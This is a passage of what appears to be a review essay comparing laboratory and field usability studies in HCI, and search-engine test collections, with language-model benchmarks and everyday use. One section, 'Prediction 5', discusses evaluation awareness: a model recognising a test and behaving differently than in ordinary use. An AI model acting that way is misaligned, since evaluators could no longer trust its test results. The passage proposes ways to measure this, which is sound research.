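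Evaluators also disagree about what counts as a problem. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Together they reported 93 problems. All four detected only 20% of these, and 46% appeared on just one evaluator's list. They agreed more about severe problems. All four detected 41% of those, and 22% appeared on only one list. In *The evaluator effect*, a review of 11 studies, Hertzum and Jacobsen found the same effect among both novice and experienced evaluators.

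A common way to measure agreement between two evaluators is to divide the number of problems that both reported by the number that at least one of them reported. If one lists 12 problems, the other lists 10 and five are on both lists, the agreement is 5/17, or 29%. Someone must still judge whether "couldn't find the save button" and "wasn't sure the data were saved" describe the same problem. Hertzum and Jacobsen found agreement between 5% and 65% across several methods, according to *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, an article from the usability research firm MeasuringU. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* puts the average at about 17% when separate teams share few conditions, such as tasks or users.

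In the 2004 study, 22 of the 37 problems appeared in both the laboratory and the hospital. That is 59% agreement by the same measure, near the top of the range for two evaluators. The comparison is loose because the same four researchers judged both sets of recordings and settled their differences by discussion, which should raise the agreement. Still, a team that wants a more complete list of problems might gain as much from a second evaluator as from a second setting.

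The evaluator effect matters most when readers compare problem counts from different studies. Kaikkonen's team and Duh's team may have had different thresholds for calling something a problem, and the number each reported depends partly on that threshold.

Small samples add to the confusion. Suppose a problem affects 20% of users. The chance that one user avoids it is 0.8, so if users are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of six meets it is

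1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74

A six-person evaluation therefore has about a one in four chance of missing it altogether. Now suppose that the problem is equally common in the laboratory and the field, and that six people take part in each. The probability that exactly one of the two groups meets it is

2 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.39

Suppose a usability problem affects 20% of users in both the laboratory and the field. If six people are tested in each setting, almost four in ten such problems will appear in only one setting and so wrongly seem to depend on it. With 20 people in each group, as in Kaikkonen's study, the figure drops to about 2%. A rarer problem, affecting 5% of users, has a 26% chance of appearing among six people and a 64% chance among 20.

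Two small studies can easily disagree about a few problems by chance, but chance does not explain the 2004 study's split of 14 laboratory-only problems to one field-only problem. If the settings had been equivalent, the two kinds should have been about equally common. The nurses in the laboratory probably did encounter more problems, likely because their sessions were longer and their tasks were assigned.

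The finding that only one problem was unique to the field is less certain, because the six 15-minute sessions covered only an hour and a half of hospital use, all during morning rounds. A problem that arises only in an emergency, or when a tired nurse hands over to the next shift, had almost no chance to occur. The study is good evidence that a realistic laboratory can reproduce most of what happens in a short field test, but weak evidence about what happens in a hospital over a year.

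### Finding faults or learning how people use a system

The disagreement was partly about what a field study is for. The 2004 study used the hospital as a second place to look for faults, and testing there was a slow and expensive way to find them. Rogers and others wanted to learn how people take up a technology: whether they keep using it, what they use it for and what they change in their lives to accommodate it.

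A list of usability problems is a poor way to record such things. In *Adapting Evaluation to Study Behaviour in Context*, Sherwood, Reeves and colleagues (2009) argue that researchers often cannot choose suitable criteria beforehand because they do not yet know how people will fit a system into their daily lives. They reflect on a series of studies in which they had to change their methods midway. For example, the makers of a tour guide app might time how quickly visitors find a museum, then discover that families mainly use the app to agree on where to have lunch.

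According to Kjeldskov and Skov, *Into the wild* (Brown, Reeves and Sherwood, 2011) argued that researchers cannot straightforwardly reproduce a field trial, because social settings vary too much, and rejected calls to standardise such trials. Brown and colleagues wanted researchers to report the particular events that shaped each trial instead of presenting their methods as a procedure for others to repeat.

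A drawback of this position is that when two trials of the same system produce different results, readers cannot tell whether the settings differed or one of the teams was mistaken. Brown and colleagues themselves found reasons for caution in their "trial of trials", a study of how investigators and participants behave during field trials. Participants adjusted their behaviour to fit what they thought the investigators expected, responding to cues that psychologists call demand characteristics. The results also depended on how the investigators ran the trial, and sometimes on the insights of a few participants.

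Brown and colleagues regarded these as unavoidable features of research outside controlled settings, which researchers could turn to their advantage. Open-ended trials are best at uncovering things nobody thought to look for. An unusually articulate participant may well notice something that 20 others would miss, and her observation can give a designer a good idea. Measuring how many users share her experience takes another kind of study.

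By 2014 Kjeldskov and Skov, who had co-written the original paper, had largely come to accept the case for long field studies. In their review, they found no definite answer to whether researchers should evaluate mobile systems in the laboratory or the field. They decided that the useful question was when and how to go into the field, and left the details to the wider research community. They also recommended that researchers stop comparing methods by the number of usability problems each one finds. Designers had become fairly good at making mobile interfaces that people could operate, and Kjeldskov and Skov now saw usability as a basic requirement, like code without bugs. The harder task was to design services that suited people's complicated lives and the many other devices they owned.

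They wanted field studies to be longer and less controlled, and complained that many were "half-tame". Of the 39 papers in their review that reported field studies, 17 included some controlled experimentation. They preferred studies like one in which 30 police officers used a location-based notification system for four months while the researchers collected questionnaires and usage logs. Their own hospital evaluation, with its short sessions and two researchers in attendance, was also half-tame by this standard.

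Their criticism of field experiments goes too far. Oulasvirta's study was partly controlled. He and his colleagues chose the route, assigned the searches and strapped cameras to the participants. That control let them compare a street with a laboratory and measure how much shorter people's spans of attention were on the street. Four months of logs from freely chosen searches would have shown whether people search on busy streets at all, but the difference in attention would have been much harder to isolate.

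Oulasvirta and Nyyssönen (2009), in *Flexible Hardware Configurations for Studying Mobile Usability*, recommend field studies when a laboratory cannot accurately simulate the key aspects of the users' environment. Researchers comparing input devices can usually stay in the laboratory, because they can stage interruptions, one-handed use and walking once somebody knows that these matter. Kjeldskov and Skov (2007), in *Studying Usability in Sitro*, came to a similar view after comparing evaluations of the patient record and of a communication system for container ships. Their simulations exposed most of the problems found in the other settings, but the hospital had a realism that was hard to achieve in a laboratory.

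This rule works only if researchers know which aspects are key. The 2004 team reproduced the beds, the patients and the morning round, but not a nurse's responsibility for someone who was actually ill. The one problem that appeared only at the hospital probably depended on that responsibility.

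## How HCI makes tasks realistic and checks that they are

To make a test realistic, a researcher copies the surroundings, tasks and equipment of real use, as in the imitation ward. The researcher also needs to check that people then behave as they would outside the test. Researchers often skip this check because data on real behaviour are hard to get.

### Building realism in

Testing every version of a design under the same artificial conditions doesn't always make the comparison fair, though researchers sometimes justify artificial tests this way. *Of Course I Wouldnʼt Do That in Real Life* (Lew, Nguyen and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with an imagined phone game in which the monsters match the player's surroundings, so that tree-like monsters appear in parks. The designers compare it with a version in which any monster can appear anywhere, and test both in a laboratory decorated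 as a park and a department store. Players are unlikely to be thrilled by a tree monster next to a fake tree, so the scenery makes the matching feature look pointless but doesn't harm the other version.

Most of their cases are imaginary, but one is a real study that avoided the problem. Its researchers had built a feature that let people grey out old files instead of deleting them, and they had participants tidy their own files on their own computers. If participants had been given a stranger's folders, they would probably have deleted nearly everything, because the files would have meant nothing to them.

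Researchers who simulate a setting should record which features of the real place they copied and which they left out. Lew and colleagues also recommend logging as much as possible in the background, so that researchers can later account for what they did not control. In one study they cite, employees used a search system to find expert colleagues. Some already knew people in the results, which could have influenced them more than anything on the screen, so the researchers recorded whether searchers knew the people listed and adjusted for it statistically.

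In studies of search engines, the physical setting is usually easy to reproduce, since most people can search at any desk, but the need behind the search is harder to imitate. A participant told to find documents about employment trends doesn't know why anyone wants them, and so can't judge whether a document is useful. *The IIR evaluation model* (Borlund, 2003) addresses this with the simulated work task, a short story that gives the participant a reason to search. In one example, the participant is about to graduate and wants to know how the job market in industry is changing and what qualifications employers will expect. The story supplies the situation and the problem, but the participant decides what to type, which documents help and when to stop.

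The story has to suit the participants. Students can easily imagine looking for a first job, but a retired person may search without real interest. Borlund also has participants search for something they really want to know. For both the invented need and the real one, the researcher records the queries, how they change, and how useful each document seemed, using degrees of usefulness rather than just yes or no. If people search in much the same way for both, the story has led to realistic searching. Borlund concluded from her own experiments that simulated needs could stand in for real ones. Both searches take place in the experiment, though, so this comparison doesn't test whether the surroundings are realistic.

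*ECOVAL* (Kieffer, Sangiorgi and Vanderdonckt, 2015) offers a way to record how realistic a usability test is. Researchers grade the test low, medium or high on six dimensions, which combine Schmuckler's stimuli, task and setting with an older HCI scheme of users, tasks, tools and environments. Brunswik's work is part of the background to ECOVAL, and both are concerned with what a test has in common with the setting outside it. However, ECOVAL has researchers grade this resemblance without requiring them to sample situations, which was Brunswik's main step.

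Kieffer and colleagues tried the framework at a plant that coats steel sheet with zinc. Operators there checked about 300 items a day and recorded the results on paper, and the team was designing a mobile replacement. In the first round, ten workers on the production line looked at paper mock-ups, pointed at the buttons and described what they would do. In the second, 18 workers in a meeting room used a clickable prototype on the intended device and walked between monitors showing photographs of the equipment.

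| Dimension | Paper, on the line | Prototype, in a meeting room |
|---|---|---|
| Signals, such as noise and heat | High | Low |
| Objects, such as equipment to check | High | Medium |
| Test medium, meaning the device | Low | High |
| User interface | Medium | Medium |
| Task | Medium | High |
| Behaviour | Low | Medium |

All ten workers on the line approved of the paper version and said it was easy and fast to navigate. The first six people to use the prototype had trouble finding their way around, and thought it "absurd" to have to confirm every entry. The team fixed these problems before testing the other 12. The average time per task fell from 35 to 20 seconds, and the number of screens from 8.6 to 3.2. Testing a working device in a meeting room had exposed faults that the paper test missed, even though the paper test took place amid real noise and heat. People can't easily tell that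 a screen is tedious until they have used it several times.

The grades are useful as a description, but combining them into one score is not useful. Kieffer and colleagues plot the six dimensions as spokes on a chart, join the points and compare the areas. By this measure, the prototype test is 1.17 times as ecologically valid as the paper one. But the area depends on the order of the spokes. If low, medium and high lie 1, 2 and 3 units from the centre, reordering the spokes alone can make the prototype's advantage as small as 4% or as large as 38%.

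In a later round, workers used the prototype beside the real production line, but none of them went to check the real equipment. They stayed seated at a table, whereas the workers in the meeting room had walked from monitor to monitor. Kieffer and colleagues concluded that fieldwork does not necessarily produce natural behaviour. They did not compare any of the rounds with how workers used a finished system, so they could not say which round best predicted that use.

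### Comparing a study with real behaviour

Password researchers often ask people to make up a password for a pretend account, then measure how hard it is to guess. People may take less care over an account that protects nothing, or more care because somebody is watching. Researchers can seldom check this by comparing the made-up passwords with people's real ones, because real passwords are secret.

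In *On the Ecological Validity of a Password Study*, Sascha Fahl and colleagues (2013) compared the passwords that 645 people at a German university created for a study with the passwords the same people used for their university accounts. Some participants took part online and others in a laboratory. About 30% of them had not behaved in the study as they normally did. Fahl and colleagues still considered such studies useful, partly because participants' own reports of whether they had behaved differently helped to identify the less authentic passwords.

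A researcher can reasonably use a study like this to compare two sets of password rules, if the untypical 30% are spread evenly between them. Estimating how many real accounts an attacker could break into is riskier, because the untypical passwords may be the weakest ones. The 30% figure also comes from one university and one kind of account, so a researcher studying banking passwords would need to repeat the comparison with bank customers.

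### When participants try to help

People also behave differently in a study because of demand characteristics, which are cues about what the researcher expects. These include the instructions, the room, the researcher's manner and whatever participants have heard about the experiment. Most participants want to help, although a few resent the researcher and try to spoil the result.

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured the effect of such a cue. In Bangalore, an interviewer played the same music video on two identical phones and asked whether one looked better or both looked the same. She mentioned that one phone used her new video player. Of 200 people, 103 preferred her phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. Among auto rickshaw drivers who spoke to a foreign interviewer through a translator, 35 preferred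 her phone and 7 preferred the other.

The team then made one video visibly worse by blurring the picture and halving the frame rate. Each cell in the table gives the answers of 50 people.

| | Preferred the worse video | Preferred the better video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, interviewer claimed neither | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers, local interviewer claimed the worse one | 18 | 29 | 3 |
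| Drivers, foreign interviewer claimed the worse one | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students, interviewer claimed neither | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students, foreign interviewer claimed the worse one | 10 | 38 | 2 |

A team that sent only the foreign interviewer would have concluded that drivers liked the worse video, the opposite of what it would have concluded by sending only the local one. The drivers' 27 to 19 preference for the worse video could easily be due to chance, but the shift from 4 to 27 is unlikely to be. Dell and colleagues could not tell whether the foreign interviewer had a larger effect because of her status or because a translator was also present.

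One student who had watched two identical videos praised the interviewer's player for its better frame rate and reduced blur, so participants may not have been just polite. Detailed, sincere reasons are therefore weak evidence that a participant has noticed a real difference. Dell and colleagues advise interviewers not to reveal which design is theirs, and to favor facts about what people do over opinions. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) provide some support for this advice in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*. They found that calling a device "new" changed people's preferences more than their performance, although people also missed their targets 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse.

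Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, looked at what people do when a study puts nothing of theirs at risk. They recruited 67 customers of one bank to carry out simple tasks on its website, such as looking up the date of the last statement. Two groups played a doctor with an invented account, and one of them were also told that he cared about protecting his password. A third group logged in to their own accounts. The researchers made the site look steadily more suspicious, though the connection was secure throughout.

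The researchers first removed the signs of an encrypted connection, and everyone whose response they could verify entered a password anyway. Next they removed the picture each customer had chosen to recognise the bank's real site. Only two of 60 people stopped, both using their own accounts. Finally they replaced the login page with a full-page security warning. Ten of the 18 ordinary role players continued past it and entered a password, as did 12 of the 17 role players who were supposed to care about security, but only eight of the 22 people using their own accounts did.

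The evidence that role playing makes people careless is weaker than the abstract suggests. The difference between account holders and all the role players together was statistically significant (P = 0.037), so chance alone would seldom produce one so large. The difference between account holders and the ordinary role players was not significant (P = 0.184). The direction of the effect is plausible, so the result is a good reason to distrust role play in security studies, but the groups were too small to give a good estimate of the effect's size. Telling people to imagine caring about security did not make them more careful.

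In *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, Patrick (2007) argued that even people using their own accounts probably ignored more warnings than they would have at home, because they were in a Harvard classroom working through a researcher's list of tasks. The tasks required them to log in, so anyone who refused would feel that they had failed. Three people had also declined to take part because of privacy concerns, which removed some of the most cautious customers. Patrick suggested asking people to prepare an investment plan, so that logging in to the bank would be a minor step. His criticism affects the percentages more than the comparison between groups, because the role players worked in the same classroom with the same sheets.

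Developers of language models have a related problem, since some models can recognise a test.

### Test collections for search engines

HCI's closest precedent for a benchmark comes from research on search engines. A test collection contains a fixed set of documents, a set of topics and a list of the documents that human assessors judged relevant to each topic. In batch evaluation, a script sends each topic to the engine and scores the returned ranking. This method goes back to the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s, and since the 1990s the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) has provided shared collections.

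A common score is average precision. For each relevant document, the script calculates what share of the documents down to that rank are relevant, then averages these shares over all the relevant documents. Suppose a topic has two relevant documents. Engine A ranks them first and fourth, and engine B ranks them second and fifth:

A: (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75

B: (1/2 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.45

Engine B's score is 40% lower, yet its user has only to look one place further down the list for each document.

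In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000) tested whether ranking formulas with better scores helped searchers. They first tried various formulas for ranking newspaper articles, using 14 topics from earlier TREC collections. The baseline gave most weight to words frequent in an article but rare elsewhere. The best alternative, a version of Okapi, raised average precision from 0.21 to 0.39, a gain of 81%.

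They then recruited 12 librarians and 12 graduate students to search on six new topics. Each person searched three topics with the Okapi formula and three with the baseline formula, using the same interface. One task was to find as many countries as possible that import Cuban sugar and save an article for each. Searchers had 20 minutes per topic. Their saved articles covered 39% of the known answers with Okapi and 33% with the baseline. This relative improvement of about 18% was not statistically significant, and all of it came from the Cuban sugar topic.

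When the researchers ran the batch test on the six new topics, Okapi's advantage shrank from 81% to 17.6%, almost the same as the searchers' improvement on those topics. The researchers thought the new topics might have been easier for the baseline, because each had about three times as many relevant articles. Choosing the best of several formulas on only 14 topics probably inflated the 81% figure as well. With so few people and topics, the experiment could not reliably have detected a gain as small as the searchers', so it does not show that the better engine failed to help them.

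The results for individual topics are harder to reconcile, because the batch scores were a poor guide to which topics people would find easier. For a topic on declining birth rates, Okapi's average precision was four times the baseline's, but searchers did no better with Okapi. On two other topics, Okapi scored worse than the baseline, but searchers did no worse with it.

Turpin and Hersh (2001), in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, looked for an explanation. They had another 24 people answer six factual questions, using engines with average precision of 0.27 and 0.35. Again, the number of questions people answered did not differ significantly. The better engine still ranked relevant documents higher for the queries that people typed, so its advantage in batch tests also held for real users' queries. But people using the worse engine compensated by finding what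 they needed further down the list and, in the question-answering task, by entering about three times as many queries. A batch test cannot measure this because a script does not rephrase a query when the results are bad.

Later researchers found some relation between scores and success. In *The Good and the Bad System* (2008), Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues review two studies that gave people artificial result lists of varying quality. In the first, by James Allan and colleagues, better lists helped 33 people find more facts, but improvements in the middle of the quality range made no significant difference. In the second, Turpin and Falk Scholer had 30 people search on 50 topics. Better lists did not help them find one relevant document faster, and only slightly increased the number they found in five minutes.

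Al-Maskari and colleagues ran an experiment with 56 people, 56 topics and three real search engines. For each topic, they compared the engine with the highest average precision (0.20 on average) with the one with the lowest (0.05). People had seven minutes per topic and could enter any queries. With the better engine, they entered fewer queries and saved 3.4 relevant documents, compared with 2.2 with the worse one. The advantage disappeared when the two scores were close. In the quarter of topics with the smallest relative gap, about 30%, people saved 2.5 documents with one engine and 2.3 with the other. Turpin and Hersh may have found no benefit because their two engines differed by about the same proportion.

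Al-Maskari and colleagues concluded that test collections can predict how well people search, but their design supports a narrower claim. They picked the better engine for each topic after seeing the scores, and their pick varied by topic, whereas someone choosing a search engine has to use the same one for everything. The three engines' overall averages were much closer together, at 0.09, 0.12 and 0.16, and the experiment did not test whether people would search better with the engine that had the highest average.

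## What these findings predict for language-model benchmarks

The argument from HCI to language models has three premises. A benchmark run resembles a laboratory session, because researchers choose the tasks and keep everything else constant. Everyday use of a released model resembles the field, because people bring their own tasks and nobody controls what they do next. Finally, the factors that made laboratory results misleading in HCI, such as assigned tasks, a lack of consequences and users who work around a poor system, have counterparts when people use language models. Whether people work around a poor model as searchers worked around a poor search engine is an empirical question, so the analogy is useful only if it yields predictions that could turn out wrong.

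| | Usability study | Benchmark | Everyday use of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | A recruited user | Usually nobody | Whoever opens the chatbot |
| Task | A scenario from the facilitator | A test item with a known answer | Whatever the person wants, often vaguely put |
| Setting | A room or a chosen place | A programming interface, with no memory | A chat window or another product, often with memory |
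| System | One version of an app | One version of a model | A model inside a product that keeps changing |
| Measure | Times, usability problems, satisfaction | Share of items correct | Whether people get what they need, which few researchers record |
| Duration | Usually under an hour | One reply per item | Minutes to months |

Participants in a usability study have no clear counterpart in a benchmark. In a usability study, researchers keep the system fixed and observe people using it, so if six nurses have different trouble with the same patient record, the differences come from the nurses and their work. In a benchmark, researchers keep the questions fixed and observe the model. The model can be treated as the system, which makes the benchmark a usability test without users, or as the participant, which makes it a psychology experiment with the questions as stimuli. HCI's findings about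 how well a person and a system perform together apply to a benchmark only if it includes a person. Its findings about how people react to being studied apply only if models react in some similar way.

### Who brought the idea to language models

In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) complained that researchers put quantity of data ahead of relevance when building benchmarks. The paper covers systems that take instructions in ordinary language, for instance to book a flight or query a database. In their ideal procedure, researchers first find people who would benefit from such a system for a particular task. They record these people working with a "wizard", a person who stands in for the system before it exists, and train a model on the recordings. People from the same group then try the model and judge it.

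Recent benchmarks departed from this procedure in five ways. Some used language generated from templates, and some set tasks that nobody needs done, such as guessing which object in a picture another player has in mind. Others collected questions from people who would never use the system, gave users a script, or allowed only one question per conversation.

Datasets of questions about images illustrate the harm. VQA, which was designed partly with blind people in mind, contains more than 750,000 questions that sighted workers wrote to stump a "smart robot". VizWiz, a later dataset, contains photographs and questions from blind people. About a fifth of their questions required reading text in the picture, and many photographs were too poor for anyone to answer the question. Models of the time struggled with VizWiz.

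Scripts also reduce ecological validity in a subtler way, because users can copy their wording. One user, whose script was to look for a restaurant in the south serving Chinese food, typed almost the same words, where most people would probably have typed "Chinese restaurant". Borlund's simulated work tasks carry the same risk, since their stories supply vocabulary as well as a motive.

The procedure that de Vries and colleagues proposed starts from a known task and a known group of users, and a general-purpose model has neither. In *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, Liao and Xiao (2023) address this problem and distinguish two kinds of realism. Context realism is how closely an evaluation matches the situation in which people will use the model. Human requirement realism is how well its measures reflect what those people need.

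Liao and Xiao give the example of a model that summarises old emails and chats to help someone write the next message. Its users need a summary that covers the important points, is easy to understand and helps them decide what to write. A standard benchmark might instead compare the model's summary of a news article with one by a journalist, which takes little effort but is low on both kinds of realism. Human raters can judge several qualities, such as fluency and accuracy, which brings the measures closer to what people need. But researchers have to recruit and train them, and a rater with no message to write can't easily tell whether a summary would help. Studies with real users doing their own tasks are the most realistic in both ways, but they also take the most researcher time and inconvenience participants the most. Liao and Xiao put simulated users somewhere in the middle, provided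 that researchers base them on studies of real users and check them against real data.

Liao and Xiao recommend starting with the expensive methods. A field study would establish what people need, raters would then judge outputs against those needs, and an automatic score would come last, with each step checked against the one before. The advice is sensible, but they offer no experiment showing that scores developed this way predict success in use any better. They also reject measuring general abilities, as an intelligence test does. That goes too far if an abstract score turns out to predict success in use, which is how neuropsychologists justify some of their tests. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that journalists, who are among the intended readers of benchmark scores, seldom rely on existing benchmarks when deciding which model to use for a task.

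### Prediction 1: good simulation finds most failures that do not depend on people

The imitation ward exposed all but one of the problems that nurses had in the hospital. Kjeldskov and colleagues counted seven problems with how the patient record responded to its surroundings, and all seven came up in both places, even though testing these features seemed to require a real building. A benchmark that closely copies a particular use of a language model should likewise expose most of the faults in the model's own answers, such as a bill added up wrongly or an outdated closing time.

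To test this, researchers could collect failures from everyday use and give the model the full input from each one several times. A failure that keeps recurring doesn't depend on what the person did afterwards. If a benchmark built for that use missed, say, half the kinds of recurring failure, the prediction would be wrong.

Researchers would have to decide in advance what makes a simulation good. Otherwise, whenever a simulation missed something, anyone could defend the prediction by calling that simulation poor. The simulated ward was based on fieldwork. Nobody can do fieldwork for every use of a general-purpose model, so the prediction covers only uses that someone has studied.

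### Prediction 2: differences between models shrink or change when people use them

Experiments by Hersh and colleagues and Al-Maskari and colleagues suggest that a better search engine clearly helped searchers only where the gap was large, because they can work around a slightly worse one. People using a weak language model can also ask again or spot a wrong answer, and people using a strong one can leave out a fact the model needs. The gap between two models' AI-alone scores (their accuracy when given the full question) should therefore usually be larger than the gap between their user-AI scores (people's accuracy when answering with each model's help). A small gap in AI-alone scores may vanish or reverse when people use the models.

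*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) found that the model TextBabbage was the least accurate when it answered questions alone, yet people did best on nutrition questions with its help. Such results were in the minority, so the benchmark ranking still gave some indication of how well people would do with each model. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, cite a study of models that process audio, in which none of 20 existing test sets closely tracked how well the models did in interaction, though several combined might have done better.

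The prediction fails if, across many tasks, the gaps between models stay as large as before and in the same order. Establishing this takes a lot of people. Suppose two models score 80% and 70% alone, and users get about 60% of answers right with either. With 500 independent answers per model, the standard error of the gap between the user-AI scores is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.031

or about three percentage points. A study of this size cannot reliably distinguish a gap that has stayed at 10 points from one that has halved. If each person answers several questions, the answers aren't independent and the study needs to be larger still.

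### Prediction 3: deployment shows different kinds of failure

Only the nurses with real patients worried about whether the system had saved their data. If the same holds for language models, everyday use will reveal kinds of failure that benchmarks miss, as well as more cases of familiar ones. For example, a user might stop checking answers after a month of good ones, which cannot happen in a test that ends after one reply.

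De Vries and colleagues pointed out a similar gap in a common way of scoring conversations. The system receives the correct conversation up to a certain point, and evaluators score only its next reply. In real use, a user would complain if the system booked the wrong day, and the conversation would depart from the recorded one. This method never tests whether the system can recover from its own mistake. De Vries and colleagues thought that only an evaluation with a person in it could test this. A simulated user can complain too, though perhaps not in the way a person would.

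*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that even well-designed benchmarks leave some gaps between evaluation and deployment. It compares benchmarks to surrogate outcomes in drug trials, which are cheaper to measure than the outcome that matters but may only be correlated with it. It favours evaluating in stages, as drug developers do.

A large collection of deployment failures would count against this prediction if nearly all of them fit categories already drawn up from offline tests and only the frequencies differed. The categories need to be fairly specific, since "wrong answer" would cover almost anything. Several people should also sort the failures without knowing where each came from, because usability evaluators often disagree about what counts as the same problem.

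### Prediction 4: realism has several dimensions and can raise scores

HCI researchers found that a test could have realistic surroundings but an unrealistic device, or the reverse. For benchmarks, this suggests changing the questions, task, setting and user separately, and expecting some changes to make the test easier. For example, taking picture questions from blind people could have made the test easier or harder. They were not trying to stump a robot, which should have made their questions easier, but their photographs were harder to interpret.

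Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same items from nine benchmarks to seven systems through both the programming interface (API) and the chat window that ordinary users see. To change only the setting, they turned off memory, opened a new chat for each item, and submitted both versions within seconds of each other. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The largest drop in plain accuracy in the chat window was 19 points, for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to. But on BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT 5.3 Instant rose from 91.5% through the API to 93.9% in the chat window and overtook GPT 5.4 Thinking, which fell from 92.8% to 90.8%.

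The ranking of the systems was only partly the same in the two settings, with an average correlation of 0.52. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the systems' scores were within about four points of one another and the correlation was 0.11. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. As with search engines, large differences between systems held up better than small ones when conditions changed.

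Companies don't disclose exactly which version of a model runs in the chat window, so part of the difference may come from the models. The experiment also shows that researchers testing the second prediction could mistake an effect of the product for an effect of the users if they measure AI-alone scores through the API but let people use the chat window.

The prediction would be wrong if scores fell whenever researchers made any one aspect of a benchmark more realistic, because realism would then just be a form of difficulty. Wang and colleagues' averages fit that pattern better than they fit the prediction, since all seven systems did worse in the chat window. A rise of 2.4 points on 200 questions is weak evidence for the prediction.

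### Prediction 5: a subject that recognises the study behaves differently

Drivers in Bangalore changed their opinion of a video when they learned whose it was. Early researchers who ran Wizard of Oz studies, in which a person (the "wizard") plays the part of the machine, worried about a related effect. People adjust how they speak to suit the listener, so users who know that a person is typing the replies may not talk as they would to a machine. De Vries and colleagues nevertheless excused studies that didn't hide the wizard, because the slow replies would probably have shown users that a person was typing.

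In a benchmark, the subject is the model. The prediction that it will behave differently when tested holds only if it can distinguish tests from ordinary use, a capacity known as evaluation awareness, and changes its behaviour as a result. The model need not want to please anyone, because training might have produced different behaviour in response to text that looks like a test. A model that correctly identifies tests but acts the same in tests as in ordinary use would count against the prediction.

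Researchers could give a model the same task with and without signs of a test, such as a list of lettered options. Any edit to a prompt can change the answer, so they would also need a version with an equally large edit that doesn't suggest a test. The prediction would be false if models that reliably notice the signs behaved no differently over a wide range of tasks. It is easier to confirm than the others because it would hold whether a model that recognises a test does better or worse than it would in ordinary use.

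## Benchmark tasks drawn from real use

Researchers can make a benchmark's questions more realistic without recruiting users, because people have already typed millions of requests into chatbots and posted many more on forums. Most benchmark makers have not used this material. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024 and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. When another team replaced invented medical cases with patients' own descriptions, language models scored higher, but most of the improvement had little to do with how patients write.

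### What benchmark items consist of

Twenty-nine experts coded the benchmarks for Bean and colleagues, sorting the tasks into four kinds.

| Kind of task | Share of benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete real-world | Under 10% | Writing a database query to answer a question in ordinary language |
| Partly real-world | 32.3% | Shopping tasks from real people, on a mock website |
| Representative | 36.9% | Exam-style science questions |
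| Constructed | 40.7% | Questions about what the speakers in an invented conversation believe |

The shares overlap because one benchmark can contain several kinds of task, but 28.5% of the benchmarks contained only constructed tasks. "Representative" has a weaker meaning here than it did for Brunswik. An exam question resembles the science people want to know about, but its author didn't sample it from the questions they ask.

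Only 17.1% of the benchmarks included any items drawn at random from a defined pool. In one of Bean and colleagues' examples, the pool is informal text from the research-paper search engine Semantic Scholar, and the model must rewrite it as academic prose. This text may not resemble the drafts people paste into a chatbot. A benchmark that reuses an exam also takes on the exam's peculiarities. Candidates sit the American mathematics exam AIME without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score may not predict how well it handles larger ones.

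To check the coding, a second reviewer went through a random 46 of the papers. Agreement averaged 0.524 across 30 questions on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

κ = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here p is the share of papers on which both reviewers chose the same answer, and k is the number of possible answers. For a question with four possible answers, a kappa of 0.524 means the reviewers agreed on about 64% of papers, compared with 25% if they had guessed. This is moderate agreement, but it is an average, so agreement about realism in particular could be higher or lower. The percentages are therefore approximate, but a few coding errors would not change the finding that constructed tasks outnumbered complete real-world ones by more than four to one.

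### Sampling medical cases from patients

Symptom checkers are apps that advise people whether to seek emergency care, see a doctor or look after themselves. Many researchers have tested them on the same 45 cases, which clinicians wrote in 2015 partly from medical textbooks. One describes a woman with "worsening dyspnea", which most patients would call shortness of breath. Some include the results of a physical examination, which a patient at home doesn't have. In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) replaced these cases with ones they sampled by Brunswik's method.

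Researchers collected 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors answer medical questions. After removing duplicates and posts of more than 1,000 characters, they drew posts at random and kept those in which somebody had new symptoms and was deciding what to do. Forum users may have different complaints from symptom-checker users, so the team set quotas using data on what people enter into a symptom checker. For example, the quotas allowed five cases of muscle or bone pain but only one headache. The team went through 526 posts to fill the 45 places. They corrected typing errors and converted units but otherwise left the wording alone, because editing might disturb the natural relation between what patients mention and how urgently they need care. Two doctors then judged the urgency of each case independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

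Kopka and colleagues gave the cases to 198 laypeople, 12 symptom checkers and five language models. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the old and new cases. The case counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Correct advice | Clinicians' cases | Patients' cases |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 66.7% of 15 | 50.0% of 2 |
| See a doctor, not an emergency | 88.0% of 15 | 95.3% of 30 |
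| Self-care | 18.7% of 15 | 6.2% of 13 |
| All cases | 57.8% of 45 | 67.6% of 45 |

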